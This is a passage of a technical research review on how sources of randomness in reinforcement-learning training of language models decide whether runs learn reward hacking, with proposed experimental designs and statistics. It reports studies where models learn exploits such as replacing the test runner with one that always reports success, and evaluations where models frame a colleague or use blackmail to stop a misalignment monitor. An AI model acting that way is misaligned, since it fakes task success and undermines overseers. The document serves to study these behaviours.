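It isn't clear whether this would help or hinder an exploit. Losing long honest solutions would reduce the exploit's competition, but losing hard problems would remove the prompts where a successful hack has the largest advantage. To limit the bias towards easy problems, Li, Ling and colleagues developed PACE, which discards rollouts only when too many are waiting. It is more lenient towards long responses if the newer policy still assigns similar probabilities to their text.

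### Measured effects of staleness

Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 250 steps with different staleness limits. The table shows its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

| Maximum staleness | Ordinary PPO | Separate correction for old data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0% | – |
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
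| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| No limit | 34.0% | 36.9% |

With the separate correction, a staleness limit of up to eight made little difference. Ordinary PPO was much more sensitive, but it did worst at a limit of four, not at the highest limit. That run also did worst on three other tests, so the low score reflects a worse model, not just noise in the evaluation. Each result comes from one run, and all the runs used the same seed. The drop at four may therefore be a chance failure. Another run with the same seed might have avoided it, because a seed doesn't fix the timing.

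Piché and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 1,000 updates of 1,024 rollouts each. They varied how many updates the trainer made before the engine generated new rollouts. The model learned equally well per rollout with 8 and 16 updates. With 32 it learned more slowly and less stably, and with 64 training diverged.

A system that gives the engine new weights after every update reached the same reward about twice as fast as the version with 32 updates. Training remained stable even though some tokens were more than 50,000 rollouts old, or about 49 updates. A high maximum staleness can therefore be harmless if only the earliest tokens of long responses are that old.

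Staleness can also slow learning without causing a collapse. Li, Ling and colleagues found that, early in training, an eight-billion-parameter model improved more slowly as they raised the staleness limit, most clearly at a limit of eight. Within 300 steps, its best average accuracy on six tests was 41.1% with synchronous training, 36.3% with ordinary asynchronous training, and 41.3% with PACE. They report one result per method, so chance may explain part of these differences.

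The effect of staleness also depends on the algorithm. Piché and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Noukhovitch and others, which found that staleness harms common reinforcement learning algorithms but that DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, tolerates it better.

### The part of the mismatch that moves

A stale engine has older weights than the trainer, on top of the usual numerical differences between the two programs. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate these effects by running the trainer's own code on the engine's old weights. For each token,

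total difference = policy lag + numerical discrepancy

policy lag = log π_trainer(new weights) − log π_trainer(old weights)

numerical discrepancy = log π_trainer(old weights) − log π_engine(old weights)

In one experiment, small models trained on a number puzzle for 40 steps. One rollout engine used low-precision arithmetic but always had the latest weights. Another used normal arithmetic but kept its starting weights throughout. The numerical discrepancy in the low-precision engine stayed near 0.02 per token, while the policy lag in the stale engine grew about a hundredfold.

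To judge the effect on training, Li, Zhou and Lan compared each trained model with models from ordinary runs with up-to-date weights. A deviation of 1 means that they differed as much as two such ordinary runs did from each other. These are the results for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged over three runs:

| Correction | Low precision: deviation | Low precision: accuracy | Stale weights: deviation | Stale weights: accuracy |
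|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| Importance weights, capped at 2 | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |

Ordinary training reached 46.5%. Score centring subtracts the average update that the engine's probabilities would produce at each token, which removes most of the bias from a constant discrepancy. It works less well for stale weights because each update increases the policy lag, the lag adds an error to the next update, and that error increases the lag further.

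Importance weights can interrupt this loop until a few tokens get most of the weight. Li, Zhou and Lan track this with the effective sample size, which as a share of the batch is

(sum of weights)² / (number of tokens × sum of squared weights)

It equals 1 when all weights are the same. In runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it fell below one half at step 11. From then on, the runs moved away from ordinary training and ended at 0.5% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for ordinary training.

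The paper's method combines centring and clipping, and updates the engine's weights whenever the effective sample size falls below one half. Three runs with the larger model each made one such update, at steps 20, 35 and 36, and reached an average accuracy of 51.9%. Without these updates, two of three runs ended below the starting model's accuracy. When importance weights were combined with the same update rule, one of three runs collapsed. When rollouts are stale, whether a run fails can therefore depend on chance, though in the earlier experiment with very old rollouts, all three seeds collapsed in the same rollout batch.

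In the method's runs that collapsed without new weights, the trainer had shifted towards tokens that the starting policy gave a probability below 0.1%. These tokens accounted for about 90% of the policy's change. The stale engine rarely wrote them, so the grader could rarely reward or penalise them. An exploit that only the newer policy writes would likewise receive no reward until the engine got newer weights. However, keeping the same weights for 40 updates is extreme, since many systems allow only one to eight.

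### Could timing decide whether a run finds an exploit?

None of these experiments measured reward hacking, so we can only infer whether timing affects it from how asynchronous training works. Timing can make two runs diverge by putting different rollouts in their batches. Bitwise repeatable GPU routines don't prevent this, because the trainer receives different data in each run.

With a fixed schedule, in which the trainer always uses the complete previous batch and the engine changes weights only between batches, a slow machine delays the run without changing the order of the data. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used a lag of one update in their reward-hacking runs. In the delay model, that lag would reduce an exploit's growth only from 10% to 9.2% per step, and the reduction would be the same in every run.

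Even with a looser schedule, differences in average staleness between runs with the same settings probably matter little. In the delay model, changing the delay from eight steps to seven or nine shifts the timing of a hundredfold rise by only about three steps out of 75, or about 4%. The spreads estimated for Deng and colleagues' repeated runs with a random prompt order are much larger, at 28% and 46%.

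Timing probably affects an exploit mainly by changing which rollouts the engine samples and which ones share a batch. Like rounding differences, these changes could decide whether a run learns the exploit if it is rare enough that a few samples matter. Time-outs may be an exception, because they can favour a fast exploit over slow honest solutions throughout a run. On a busier cluster, the exploit could have a larger advantage at every step.

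## What "the seed" changed in published reward-hacking experiments

One seed usually controls several sources of randomness, so when repeated reward-hacking runs end differently, we can tell that chance played a part but not which sources caused the difference. Some studies don't report what changed between their repeats.

### What changed between repeats

*MLToolBench* defines the seed most clearly. Its seeds vary task order and rollout sampling. The method rewards an action partly by how much more likely that action becomes when the model can see solutions to the task. During training, each run adds its own new solutions to the collection, so two runs may come to reward the same action differently.

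Golechha and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on each of their document-trained models with two random seeds, but they don't report what the seed controls. Both runs of a model apparently started from the same document-trained version, so the seed would have affected only the reinforcement learning. It could have changed the prompt order, the rollout sampling and the LoRA adapter's starting values. They released their settings but not their training code, which depends on internal infrastructure.

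In Jose and Stastny's "per-seed" scores, "seed" instead means a written instruction for Petri, an automated auditor that plays out test scenarios with a model. They used 101 scenarios and repeated each training condition four or five times, but their methods section doesn't list what changed between the repeats.

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, compared three runs of an eight-billion-parameter agent without reporting a seed. The runs differ in the step at which the researchers saved the model and, in one case, in the learning rate. The learning-rate difference is unclear, because the paper lists the same value as both the standard setting and the exception. Training was asynchronous, with rollouts up to 16 steps old, so timing probably varied between runs too.

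In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. They repeated the training with independent seeds to see whether a change in the reward had a larger effect than chance.

The table also includes three experiments from earlier sections. GPU arithmetic probably varied in all of them.

| Study | Runs | What changed between repeats | What is unclear or uncontrolled | What differed |
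|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues, documents without hints | 2 for each of 4 models | An undefined seed | Which sources the seed set | Misalignment, but not whether a model hacked |
| Jose and Stastny | 4 or 5 per condition | Not listed | All sources | Misalignment, and whether a run hacked |
| EleutherAI | Not given | Many settings | All sources | Little: hacking rose slowly, if at all |
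| Deng and colleagues | 10 per recipe | Rollout sampling | Adapter's starting values, time limits | Onset |
| Lyu and colleagues, core runs | 3 per judge and problem set | Fine-tuning data, planted doses, sampling | Which change mattered | Whether, when and which exploit took hold |
| Wong and colleagues, easier problems | 10 | Problem order, sampling | Which change mattered | Whether a run hacked (6 of 10 did) |
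| *MLToolBench* | 3 per method | Task order, sampling | Each run's own solution collection | Success rate, by 1 to 2 points |
| Raoof and colleagues | 3 | Saved step, learning rate in one run | Sampling, timing | Single benchmarks, by 4 to 5 points |
| Mendi and Bent | Several seeds | An independent seed | Which sources the seed set | Enough to hide the effect of the reward |

### Both seeds learned the same hack

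Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to reproduce Anthropic's 2025 finding that models which learn to reward hack can also become misaligned in unrelated situations. They trained models on roughly 70,000 synthetic documents describing three hacks, then used reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, with prompts that didn't mention the hacks. Before the reinforcement learning, the models almost never used the hacks without a hint.

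As described earlier, both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did in either run. If the model made no difference and chance alone had picked the four hacking runs out of eight, each model's two runs would match about 9% of the time (6 of the 70 possible selections). The evidence that the model mattered more than the seed is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

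The prompt also mattered. Golechha and colleagues accidentally ran an experiment in which they trained the same document-trained models with a prompt that described the hacks and told the model not to use them, and all four models learned to hack.

The researchers had also adjusted the setup until hacking became consistent. They switched to harder problems, and for the document-trained models they used larger groups of rollouts and let rare tokens gain more probability per update. These changes probably made the seed matter less, so the agreement between seeds may not hold in an environment that nobody has tuned to produce hacking.

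Whether a run is recorded as hacking can also depend on when it stops. In several long runs, reward fell to nearly zero after the model had learned to hack, and the model later learned to hack again. Someone who looked only at the low point would have recorded no hacking.

### The same hack, but different misalignment

The Olmo runs differed much more in what else they learned. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and can expand its role by framing a human colleague for a compliance violation. In another, it can use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misalignment.

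| Model and seed | Frames a colleague | Disrupts the monitor | Overall misalignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

If each percentage comes from 100 samples, as in Jose and Stastny's versions of these tests, sampling error could explain the 10-point gap in framing between the larger models, but probably not the 26-point gap between the smaller ones, which is nearly four times its standard error. But the researchers picked a checkpoint by hand from each run, soon after hacking peaked. Misalignment changes during training, so some of the gap may come from the choice of checkpoint.

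With the accidental hints in the prompt, the smaller model framed its colleague in 44% of cases under seed 1 and 71% under seed 2. This reverses the earlier order, so seed 1 doesn't consistently produce the more misaligned model.

### Do average scores repeat better?

The overall scores of the two smaller Olmo models differ by only 2.8 points, despite the 26-point gap in framing, largely because of how the overall score is calculated. It matches the sum of four test scores divided by six, apparently because two dropped tests still count as zero. The gap in framing therefore moves the overall score by only 4.3 points, and seed 2's worse results on the other three tests offset 1.5 of those points.

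Raoof and colleagues found a similar pattern without any reward hacking. Their three runs averaged between 19.7% and 21.7% over three benchmarks, but scored between 8.6% and 13.5% on one of them, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. The ranges on the individual benchmarks average 4.4 points. If scores on the benchmarks varied independently, averaging all three would shrink the range to about 2.5 points, close to the 2.0 observed.

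When Raoof and colleagues evaluated the same saved model twice, most benchmark scores changed by 0.3 to 3.7 points, and the score on a finance benchmark with only 50 tasks changed by about 11 points. They concluded that most of the variation on single benchmarks came from evaluation noise rather than differences between the trained models.

The same problem affects Mendi and Bent's comparison of two rewards. One reward counted only correct decisions, while the other added a bonus when the model's decision depended on its written reasoning. The model trained on the first reward missed 39.5% of the moments when it should have spoken, and the model trained on the second missed 47.4%. All the published miss rates in this comparison are consistent with a test set of 38 such moments, which would mean 15 misses against 18. The models' overall scores were 0.520 and 0.549 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mendi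 and Bent treat the two models as indistinguishable because the differences fall within the variation between seeds.

Their set-up may also have made each update unusually dependent on luck. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all eight rollouts received the same reward, so the advantages were zero and, with 16 prompts per step, a typical update depended on a single prompt. More varied sampling and larger groups reduced the share of groups with zero advantages to about 3 in 16, but the model's performance levelled off in the same range.

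In *MLToolBench*, average scores varied little between seeds under both training methods. Ordinary training on the task's outcome gave success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% on tasks like those in training, and the new method scored about 21 points higher with every seed. With only three runs, the size of the variation is uncertain. The new method's standard deviation was 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 3.8. The comparison also covers only success rates, so it doesn't establish whether the agents' habits, such as which diagnostic tools they used, were similar across seeds.

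Average scores seem to repeat better than particular behaviours, but partly because averaging hides differences between runs and small test sets exaggerate them. Reward hacking is also a particular behaviour, and it repeated perfectly within Golechha and colleagues' pairs. A plausible explanation is that training rewarded the hack directly until the model used it nearly all the time. Training neither rewarded nor punished framing a colleague, so the level of that behaviour could differ between runs.

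### Why the run is the unit of analysis

More test samples give a more precise picture of one trained model, but they can't show what another run would have produced. If a study evaluates k runs with n samples each, the variance of the overall mean is

σ²_run / k + σ²_sample / (kn)

where σ_run is the standard deviation between runs and σ_sample is the standard deviation between samples from the same model. Increasing n shrinks only the second term.

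The two smaller Olmo models have an average framing rate of 52%. Pooling 100 samples from each and treating them as 200 independent observations would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7 points either way. Treating the two runs as two observations gives an interval of 165 points either way, which covers every possible rate. Two runs can show that outcomes vary, but they are too few to give a useful estimate of the average over many runs.

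Jose and Stastny give both kinds of interval. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems, usually for only 24 steps. Some runs started from a version of the model that they had first fine-tuned on about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable. They hoped this would keep hacking from leading to wider misalignment, but the four document-trained models that learned to hack had higher misalignment scores (0.37 to 0.55) than five hacking models trained without the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

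They tested the difference with a permutation test, using one score per run. There are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine. If the documents had no effect, each choice would be equally likely to be the document-trained group. The actual grouping gives the largest possible difference between the group means, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008, the lowest possible with so few runs.

All four runs apparently started from the same document-trained model. If chance during that fine-tuning made the model unusually prone to misalignment, it affected all four runs, and more reinforcement learning runs from the same model wouldn't remove the problem. The result is good evidence about this particular model, but weaker evidence about the usual effect of training on such documents. The runs in *MLToolBench* also share a checkpoint, and *MLToolBench* notes that its seeds measure variation only during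 reinforcement learning.

The number of training runs may also help explain why the two reward-hacking studies disagree. Jose and Stastny found that a prompt calling hacking acceptable during training kept misalignment close to that of models that never hacked. Golechha and colleagues tested six prompts and saw no clear benefit, but they trained only one model per prompt. The studies also used different models and environments, which could also have contributed to the disagreement. But with gaps as large as 26 points between seeds, one run per prompt isn't enough to determine whether these prompts help.

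### The starting model and the environment

The starting model also changed how reliably Jose and Stastny's runs learned to hack. Nearly every run that started from the model trained on the documents was hacking within 10 to 15 steps, while runs from the original model learned more slowly and less reliably. The documents described the hacks and presented them favourably, and either could have raised the model's initial propensity to hack.

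EleutherAI had the opposite problem with its Qwen 3 models, which were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. EleutherAI tried many variations, such as changing the mix of exploits and allowing second attempts with feedback. Each kind of exploit had its own flawed grader, and a secure grader served as a comparison.

In the one run that EleutherAI plots, the gap between the flawed and the secure grader's rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. This gap overstates the hacking, because many of the differences came from faulty programs that weren't hacks but still passed the flawed graders' weak tests. The report doesn't include the number of runs, so it can't provide a hacking rate. But failure to produce hacking under many different settings is harder to blame on an unlucky seed than failure in a single run.

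A separate fine-tuning experiment suggests that the models differed more in their propensity to hack than in their ability to do so. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to hack, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new exploits. Without being asked, GPT-OSS used about 25% and Qwen used less than 5%.

Neither model family is consistently prone or resistant to hacking. Deng and colleagues' Qwen 3 models readily learned a single loophole that worked on every problem. GPT-OSS-120B didn't hack in Golechha and colleagues' runs without hints, but it hacked reliably in Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Yudelson and Ivanov planted no documents, used a wider range of programming environments, and introduced the environments in an order meant to encourage exploration.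 The model learned to replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success.

Comparisons between models also reflect differences in how the models were prepared. Golechha and colleagues started with Olmo models that had no instruction training, but with GPT-OSS models that OpenAI had already finished training. Yudelson and Ivanov had more trouble finding good settings for their second model, Kimi K2.5, than for GPT-OSS, and they note that they may have tried too few seeds and settings overall.

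The repeated runs can't show which source of randomness within the seed made the results differ. The 26-point gap between the smaller Olmo models could have started with the adapter's initial values, the order of the problems, a few sampled tokens or a rounding difference. Deng and colleagues' repeats come closest to ruling out one of these sources, because they all use the same prompt order.

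## Experiments that separate the sources

To find out which source of randomness made two runs differ, researchers have to change one source and keep the others fixed. A single seed doesn't allow this, so each source needs its own random generator, as in the Breakout experiment of Nagarajan and colleagues. A GRPO run needs one for the adapter's starting values, one for the prompt order, one for token sampling, and one for any randomness in the environment or the grader.

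### Keeping the sampling noise in place

Giving token sampling its own random number generator does not fully isolate it, because with an ordinary generator, one extra token in a response shifts the random numbers for every later response.

Counter-based generators avoid this. Salmon, Moraes and colleagues, in *Parallel Random Numbers*, describe generators that calculate random numbers directly from a counter and a key, and the software library *Random123* provides three families of them. A training job can use such a generator to tie the noise to a place in the run:

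noise = f(sampling seed, step, prompt, rollout index, token position)

If one rollout changes, the noise for all the others stays the same.

Two common inference engines already do part of this. The source code of vLLM derives the noise for each token from the request's seed and the token's position. LMSYS added a seeded sampling function to SGLang that generates a random number g(v) for every possible token v and picks the token with the largest value of

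log p(v) + g(v)

where p(v) is the token's probability. The numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, which makes the chance of picking each token exactly p(v). With the same noise, two almost identical policies still pick the same token in most draws.

The training job still has to choose a seed for each request, and simple rules can go wrong. In its repeatable mode, SGLang uses the seed 42 unless the request contains another one. With that default, all sixteen rollouts for a prompt would be identical and every advantage would be zero, so SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* tells users to give each response in a GRPO group a different seed. verl-omni's *Source code for verl_omni.workers.config.diffusion.rollout* adds the step number to a base seed. A job with seed 42 would then have the same sum at step 1 as a job with seed 43 at step 0, so two supposedly independent runs could share their noise,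 one step apart. Hashing the seed and the step together avoids this overlap.

The key also determines what "the same sampling seed" means when the prompt order changes. If the key contains the training step, a prompt that moves from step 5 to step 40 gets new noise. If it contains the number of the pass through the data instead, the prompt keeps its noise wherever it moves within that pass. In a similar experiment with images, Jordan reordered the data under a fixed augmentation seed, so the network saw the same randomly altered pictures in a different order. The pass number is better for experiments that vary prompt order and sampling separately.

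### Checking that a run repeats

The basic test is to run the same job twice and compare the weights. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, did this before an experiment on a small transformer that learns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Truong continued training twice from each of three checkpoints with the same seed, and required the weights, the optimizer's stored state and the raw outputs to match to the last bit. Two different networks can have the same rounded accuracy, so matching accuracy would not have been enough. For the same reason, matching reward curves are weak evidence that two reinforcement learning runs are identical.

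Logging checksums at every step helps locate where two runs diverge. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file or array, and it almost always changes if any bit does. If the tokens match but the rewards don't, the difference came from the grader. If the rewards match but the gradients don't, it came from the trainer's arithmetic.

Several published systems make repeatable training possible. LMSYS and the developers of slime, a training library, ran a GRPO job on Qwen3-8B twice and got identical curves. slime's *Reproducibility* lists the settings. They include repeatable modes for the engine and the trainer, and a fixed method for combining numbers across GPUs. Generation was 34% slower on average. In the 2025 version, results repeated only if sums were split across at most two GPUs. The tree kernels of Zhang, Ding and colleagues remove this restriction. Without them, every run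 should use the same number of GPUs.

*Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, describes a repeatable mode for the training library verl. The mode fixes the order in which the engine handles requests and which server receives each one. If the grader is a reward model, it scores one response at a time. Throughput typically falls by 10–30% without a reward model and can fall much further with one. The paper's example test compares two runs of only five steps, so it could easily miss a rare event such as a grader time-out at step 80.

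This mode doesn't work for responses that use tools. Tool response times vary between runs, so requests reach the engine in a different order. Hu and colleagues consider this unavoidable. The problem may be solvable, because the order of arrival shouldn't affect the text with keyed noise and fully batch-invariant kernels. Researchers would still have to record the tools' outputs and time-outs.

vLLM with the trainer TorchTitan offers a different kind of control. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, the engine and the trainer compute identical probabilities for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but training takes 2.4 times as long. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) reports a sixfold speed-up of TorchTitan's reinforcement learning with the match intact, and vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) mentions an extension to asynchronous training. A match between engine and trainer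 doesn't guarantee that two runs will be the same, so these systems also need the two-run test.

### Replaying the schedule

In asynchronous training, machine speed affects which rollouts reach the trainer. Researchers can't hold the speed constant, but they can record its effects and reproduce them in later runs. For every update, they need to log the rollouts in the batch, their order, and the policy version that generated each token. In the next run, the trainer waits for the listed rollouts even if others finish sooner, and the engine loads new weights at the recorded tokens. The log should also include the grader's verdicts, so that a slow program doesn't pass in one run and time out in the next.

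A replay that keeps the original schedule and sampling seed should reproduce the run exactly if the arithmetic is repeatable. Changing only the sampling seed changes the text but not the schedule, which separates the effect of sampling from that of timing. The separation isn't perfect, because a new response may be much longer than the one it replaces and would normally have reached the trainer later.

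Researchers can also give the trainer stored text and rewards instead of generating new rollouts. For 200 steps of 256 rollouts with up to 1,536 tokens each, the log contains at most 79 million tokens, or about 300 megabytes. This replay can test whether the trainer's arithmetic repeats, but not whether rounding would determine the outcome of a real run, because the stored rollouts remove the feedback loop.

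### Releasing one source or freezing one

A release-one experiment varies one source of randomness and fixes the rest, while a freeze-one experiment fixes one source and varies the rest. The two measure different things when sources interact.

In the earlier notation, with A as the prompt order and B as everything else, varying only A measures V_A + V_AB, while fixing A removes only V_A. If the interaction V_AB is large, varying the prompt order alone can make runs differ widely, but fixing it would barely make them more alike.

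The freeze-one calculation relies on the law of total variance:

total variance = average variance with A fixed + variance of the averages for different values of A

*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) used this law to separate the effect of the training data from the effect of randomness in optimisation.

Holding one source of randomness fixed sometimes greatly reduces divergence. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) compared several continuations of a video game from the same point, played by an agent that had finished training. When all continuations had the same environmental randomness, the average dispersion between them fell from 0.455 to 0.142, even though the agent still sampled its moves independently, so most of the dispersion depended on the environment's randomness.

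A release-one experiment also needs runs in which nothing varies on purpose. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source at a time on five supervised learning tasks, with 200 seeds per source, and also did 200 runs with every seed fixed. Any variation in the fixed-seed runs is numerical noise, which is also present in all the other runs. Varying the initial weights usually produced less than half as much variance as resampling the training data, and about as much as varying the data order.

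The result can also depend on the values the experimenter chooses for the fixed sources. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, therefore repeated the release-one experiment with many such values. For fine-tuning, they trained ten models that differed only in the source of interest, did this for 100 settings of the other sources, and averaged the standard deviations.

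Earlier studies had reported that language models are consistently sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt. Pecher and colleagues found that this sensitivity wasn't consistent once they accounted for interactions with other sources of randomness, such as the choice of examples.

Their method requires 1,000 fine-tuning runs per source, plus another 1,000 in which all the sources vary. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) warns that the number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of sources. The reward-hacking runs of Deng and colleagues averaged about 28 GPU hours each, so 1,000 would take about 28,000 GPU hours.

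Fixing sources is useful for finding a cause, but not for estimating how often a recipe leads to hacking. For that purpose, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many sources as possible. Runs that share a fixed source tend to have correlated outcomes. If the correlation is ρ and single runs have variance σ², the average of k runs has variance

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ²

With ten runs and a correlation of 0.2, this is 0.28σ², so the ten runs are worth only about 3.6 independent ones.

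### A crossed experiment

A crossed design combines every prompt order with every sampling seed. The model for the outcome y is

y = mean + order effect + sampling effect + interaction + residual

The residual is the difference between runs with the same order and the same sampling seed. It comes from sources that the experiment doesn't control, such as rounding. If training is bitwise repeatable, the residual is zero and one run per combination is enough.

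Here is an invented example with three orders, three sampling seeds and two runs of each combination. The numbers are the steps at which hacking began:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A | 80, 100 | 70, 90 | 120, 140 | 100 |
| Order B | 60, 80 | 110, 130 | 160, 180 | 120 |
| Order C | 100, 120 | 150, 170 | 140, 160 | 140 |
| Average | 90 | 120 | 150 | 120 |

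The variance components follow in four steps:

1. **Residual.** Repeated runs always differ by 20 steps. Two numbers that are 20 apart have a variance of 20²/2 = 200.
2. **Interaction.** If the effects simply added up, order A with seed 1 would average 100 + 90 − 120 = 70. The actual average is 90, so 20 is left over. The squared leftovers from all nine combinations add up to 2,400. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) gives 600. Half of the residual variance, or 100, is part of this figure, because each combination is an average of two runs. The interaction is therefore 500.
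3. **Order.** The order averages (100, 120 and 140) have a variance of 400. Each one still contains a third of the interaction and a sixth of the residual, which together make 200. The other 200 is the effect of order.
4. **Sampling.** The seed averages (90, 120 and 150) have a variance of 900. Subtracting the same 200 leaves 700.

The total variance is 1,600, a standard deviation of 40 steps. Sampling accounts for 44% of the variance, the interaction for 31%, and order and the residual for 12.5% each. Letting only the order vary would give a standard deviation of 30 steps (the square root of 200 + 500 + 200). Freezing the order would reduce the standard deviation only from 40 to 37.

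Eighteen runs are too few to establish any of this. In a standard significance test, the p-value is 0.25 for the order effect and 0.09 for the sampling effect. The 95% confidence interval for a variance runs from about 0.3 to 40 times the estimate with three orders, and would narrow to about 0.5 to 3.3 times with ten. Adding orders and seeds is therefore better than repeating combinations when the software is repeatable.

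### When the outcome is yes or no

If researchers record only whether a run hacked, the total variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that hacked. The same decomposition works, but a yes-or-no outcome can create an apparent interaction.

Suppose a risky prompt order and a risky sampling seed each add one point to a hidden score, and a run hacks only if it has both points. The effects on the score are additive, but only one of the four combinations leads to hacking, so the variance in outcomes splits equally among order, sampling and their interaction.

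A logistic model, which adds the effects on the log-odds scale, partly avoids this problem, but with one run per combination it can't separate the interaction from the residual. A continuous measurement would be more informative. For an exploit with fixed wording, researchers can calculate the probability that each checkpoint assigns to that wording, even if the exploit never appears in a sample.

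Some runs stop before hacking begins. Deng and colleagues set the onset for these runs to the last step, which is harmless for a median if well over half of the runs hacked earlier, but distorts averages and variances. Survival analysis instead records that such a run had not hacked by the step at which it stopped.

For example, suppose that three of five runs begin hacking at steps 60, 90 and 140. A fourth crashes at step 100 without hacking, and the fifth reaches the end, step 200, without hacking. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the share of remaining runs that stay free of hacking at each onset:

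4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.3

An estimated 30% of runs are hack-free at step 200. Counting the crashed run as hack-free would give 40%, and leaving it out would give 25%. The method assumes that the crashed run would otherwise have behaved like the rest. If training collapses for reasons related to hacking, this assumption fails, and researchers should report collapses as a separate outcome.

It also helps to report the share of runs that hack and, separately, when those runs start hacking. Wong and colleagues' longer runs on easier problems suggest that some runs may never start.

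### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose all three runs with one prompt order learn to hack and none of the three runs with another order do. If order made no difference, the three hacking runs would be equally likely to be any three of the six. Two of the 20 possible selections give such a complete split, one in each direction, so the exact two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

Other splits give the following results:

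| Hacking runs in each group | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3, 0 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 of 4, 0 of 4 | 0.03 |
| 7 of 10, 3 of 10 | 0.18 |
| 8 of 10, 2 of 10 | 0.02 |

Even ten runs per group can miss a large effect. If the true hacking rates are 80% and 20%, an experiment of this size has only about a 64% chance of a p-value below 0.05. Distinguishing a rate of 60% from one of 40% takes about 100 runs per group.

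Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. Each run with a change has a partner with the same seeds but without the change, and the test counts only pairs whose outcomes differ. If six such pairs all differ in the same direction, the two-sided p-value is 0.03. Pairing helps only if partners would tend to have the same outcome if the change had no effect, which becomes less likely as the runs diverge.

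### Branching from checkpoints

A crossed experiment shows which source matters but not when it matters. To find out when, researchers can save a run at several steps and start new continuations from each checkpoint, much as Frankle and colleagues did with image classifiers. If seven of ten continuations learn the exploit, the estimated chance of learning it from that checkpoint is 70%.

A continuation should start from exactly the same training state as the original run. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), each branch starts with the restored weights and optimizer running averages, with no new warm-up. It then receives the remaining data in a different order, arranged in blocks so that both models have used the same data at every evaluation. An asynchronous reinforcement learning job would also have to restore its queue of old rollouts.

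Each continuation needs new random numbers, so Truong seeded each one with a hash of the checkpoint's identity and the continuation's number. Reusing the same few seeds at every checkpoint would have made the results from different checkpoints depend on each other.

Let M_t be the chance that a run will learn the exploit by the end, given everything that has happened up to step t. At the start, M_0 is the overall hacking rate p. At the end, M_T is 1 if the run hacked and 0 if it didn't. If the chance is now 40%, the possible chances one step later must average 40% as well, because together they cover the same possible futures:

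average of M_(t+1), given the run so far = M_t

A sequence with this property is a martingale. Its jumps are uncorrelated, because the average of the next jump is zero whatever happened before. Averaged over many runs, the squared jumps therefore add up to the variance of the outcome:

average of (M_1 − M_0)² + … + average of (M_T − M_(T−1))² = p(1 − p)

This makes it possible to date the decision. In the following invented example, half of all runs hack, and the two possible chances at each later checkpoint are equally common:

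| Step | Chance of hacking | Average squared jump | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% in every run | – | – |
| 20 | 40% or 60% | 0.01 | 4% |
| 40 | 10% or 90% | 0.15 | 60% |
| 200 (end) | 0% or 100% | 0.09 | 36% |

Most of the outcome is settled between steps 20 and 40, but branching from a single run can't establish this, because the squared jumps in probability add up to 0.25 only on average across runs. In a run that went from 50% to 60%, 90% and 100%, for example, they would add up to 0.11.

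Sampling error makes the jumps seem larger than they are. With ten continuations, an estimate near 50% has a variance of 0.025. The squared difference between two such estimates is too high by about 0.05, which is five times the true value at step 20 in the example.

A design that needs less compute avoids this bias. Across many runs, the correlation between the outcomes of two continuations from the same checkpoint equals the share of the outcome variance already determined by that checkpoint. In the example, it would be 4% at step 20 and 64% at step 40. The original run can serve as one of the two continuations, so each checkpoint needs only one more. With 20 original runs, the standard error is about 22 percentage points when the true correlation is near zero, which is small enough to distinguish 4% from 64% but not from 30%.

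The scores of Bjorck and colleagues' paired robots were nearly uncorrelated, so very little of the outcome was determined at the start of training.

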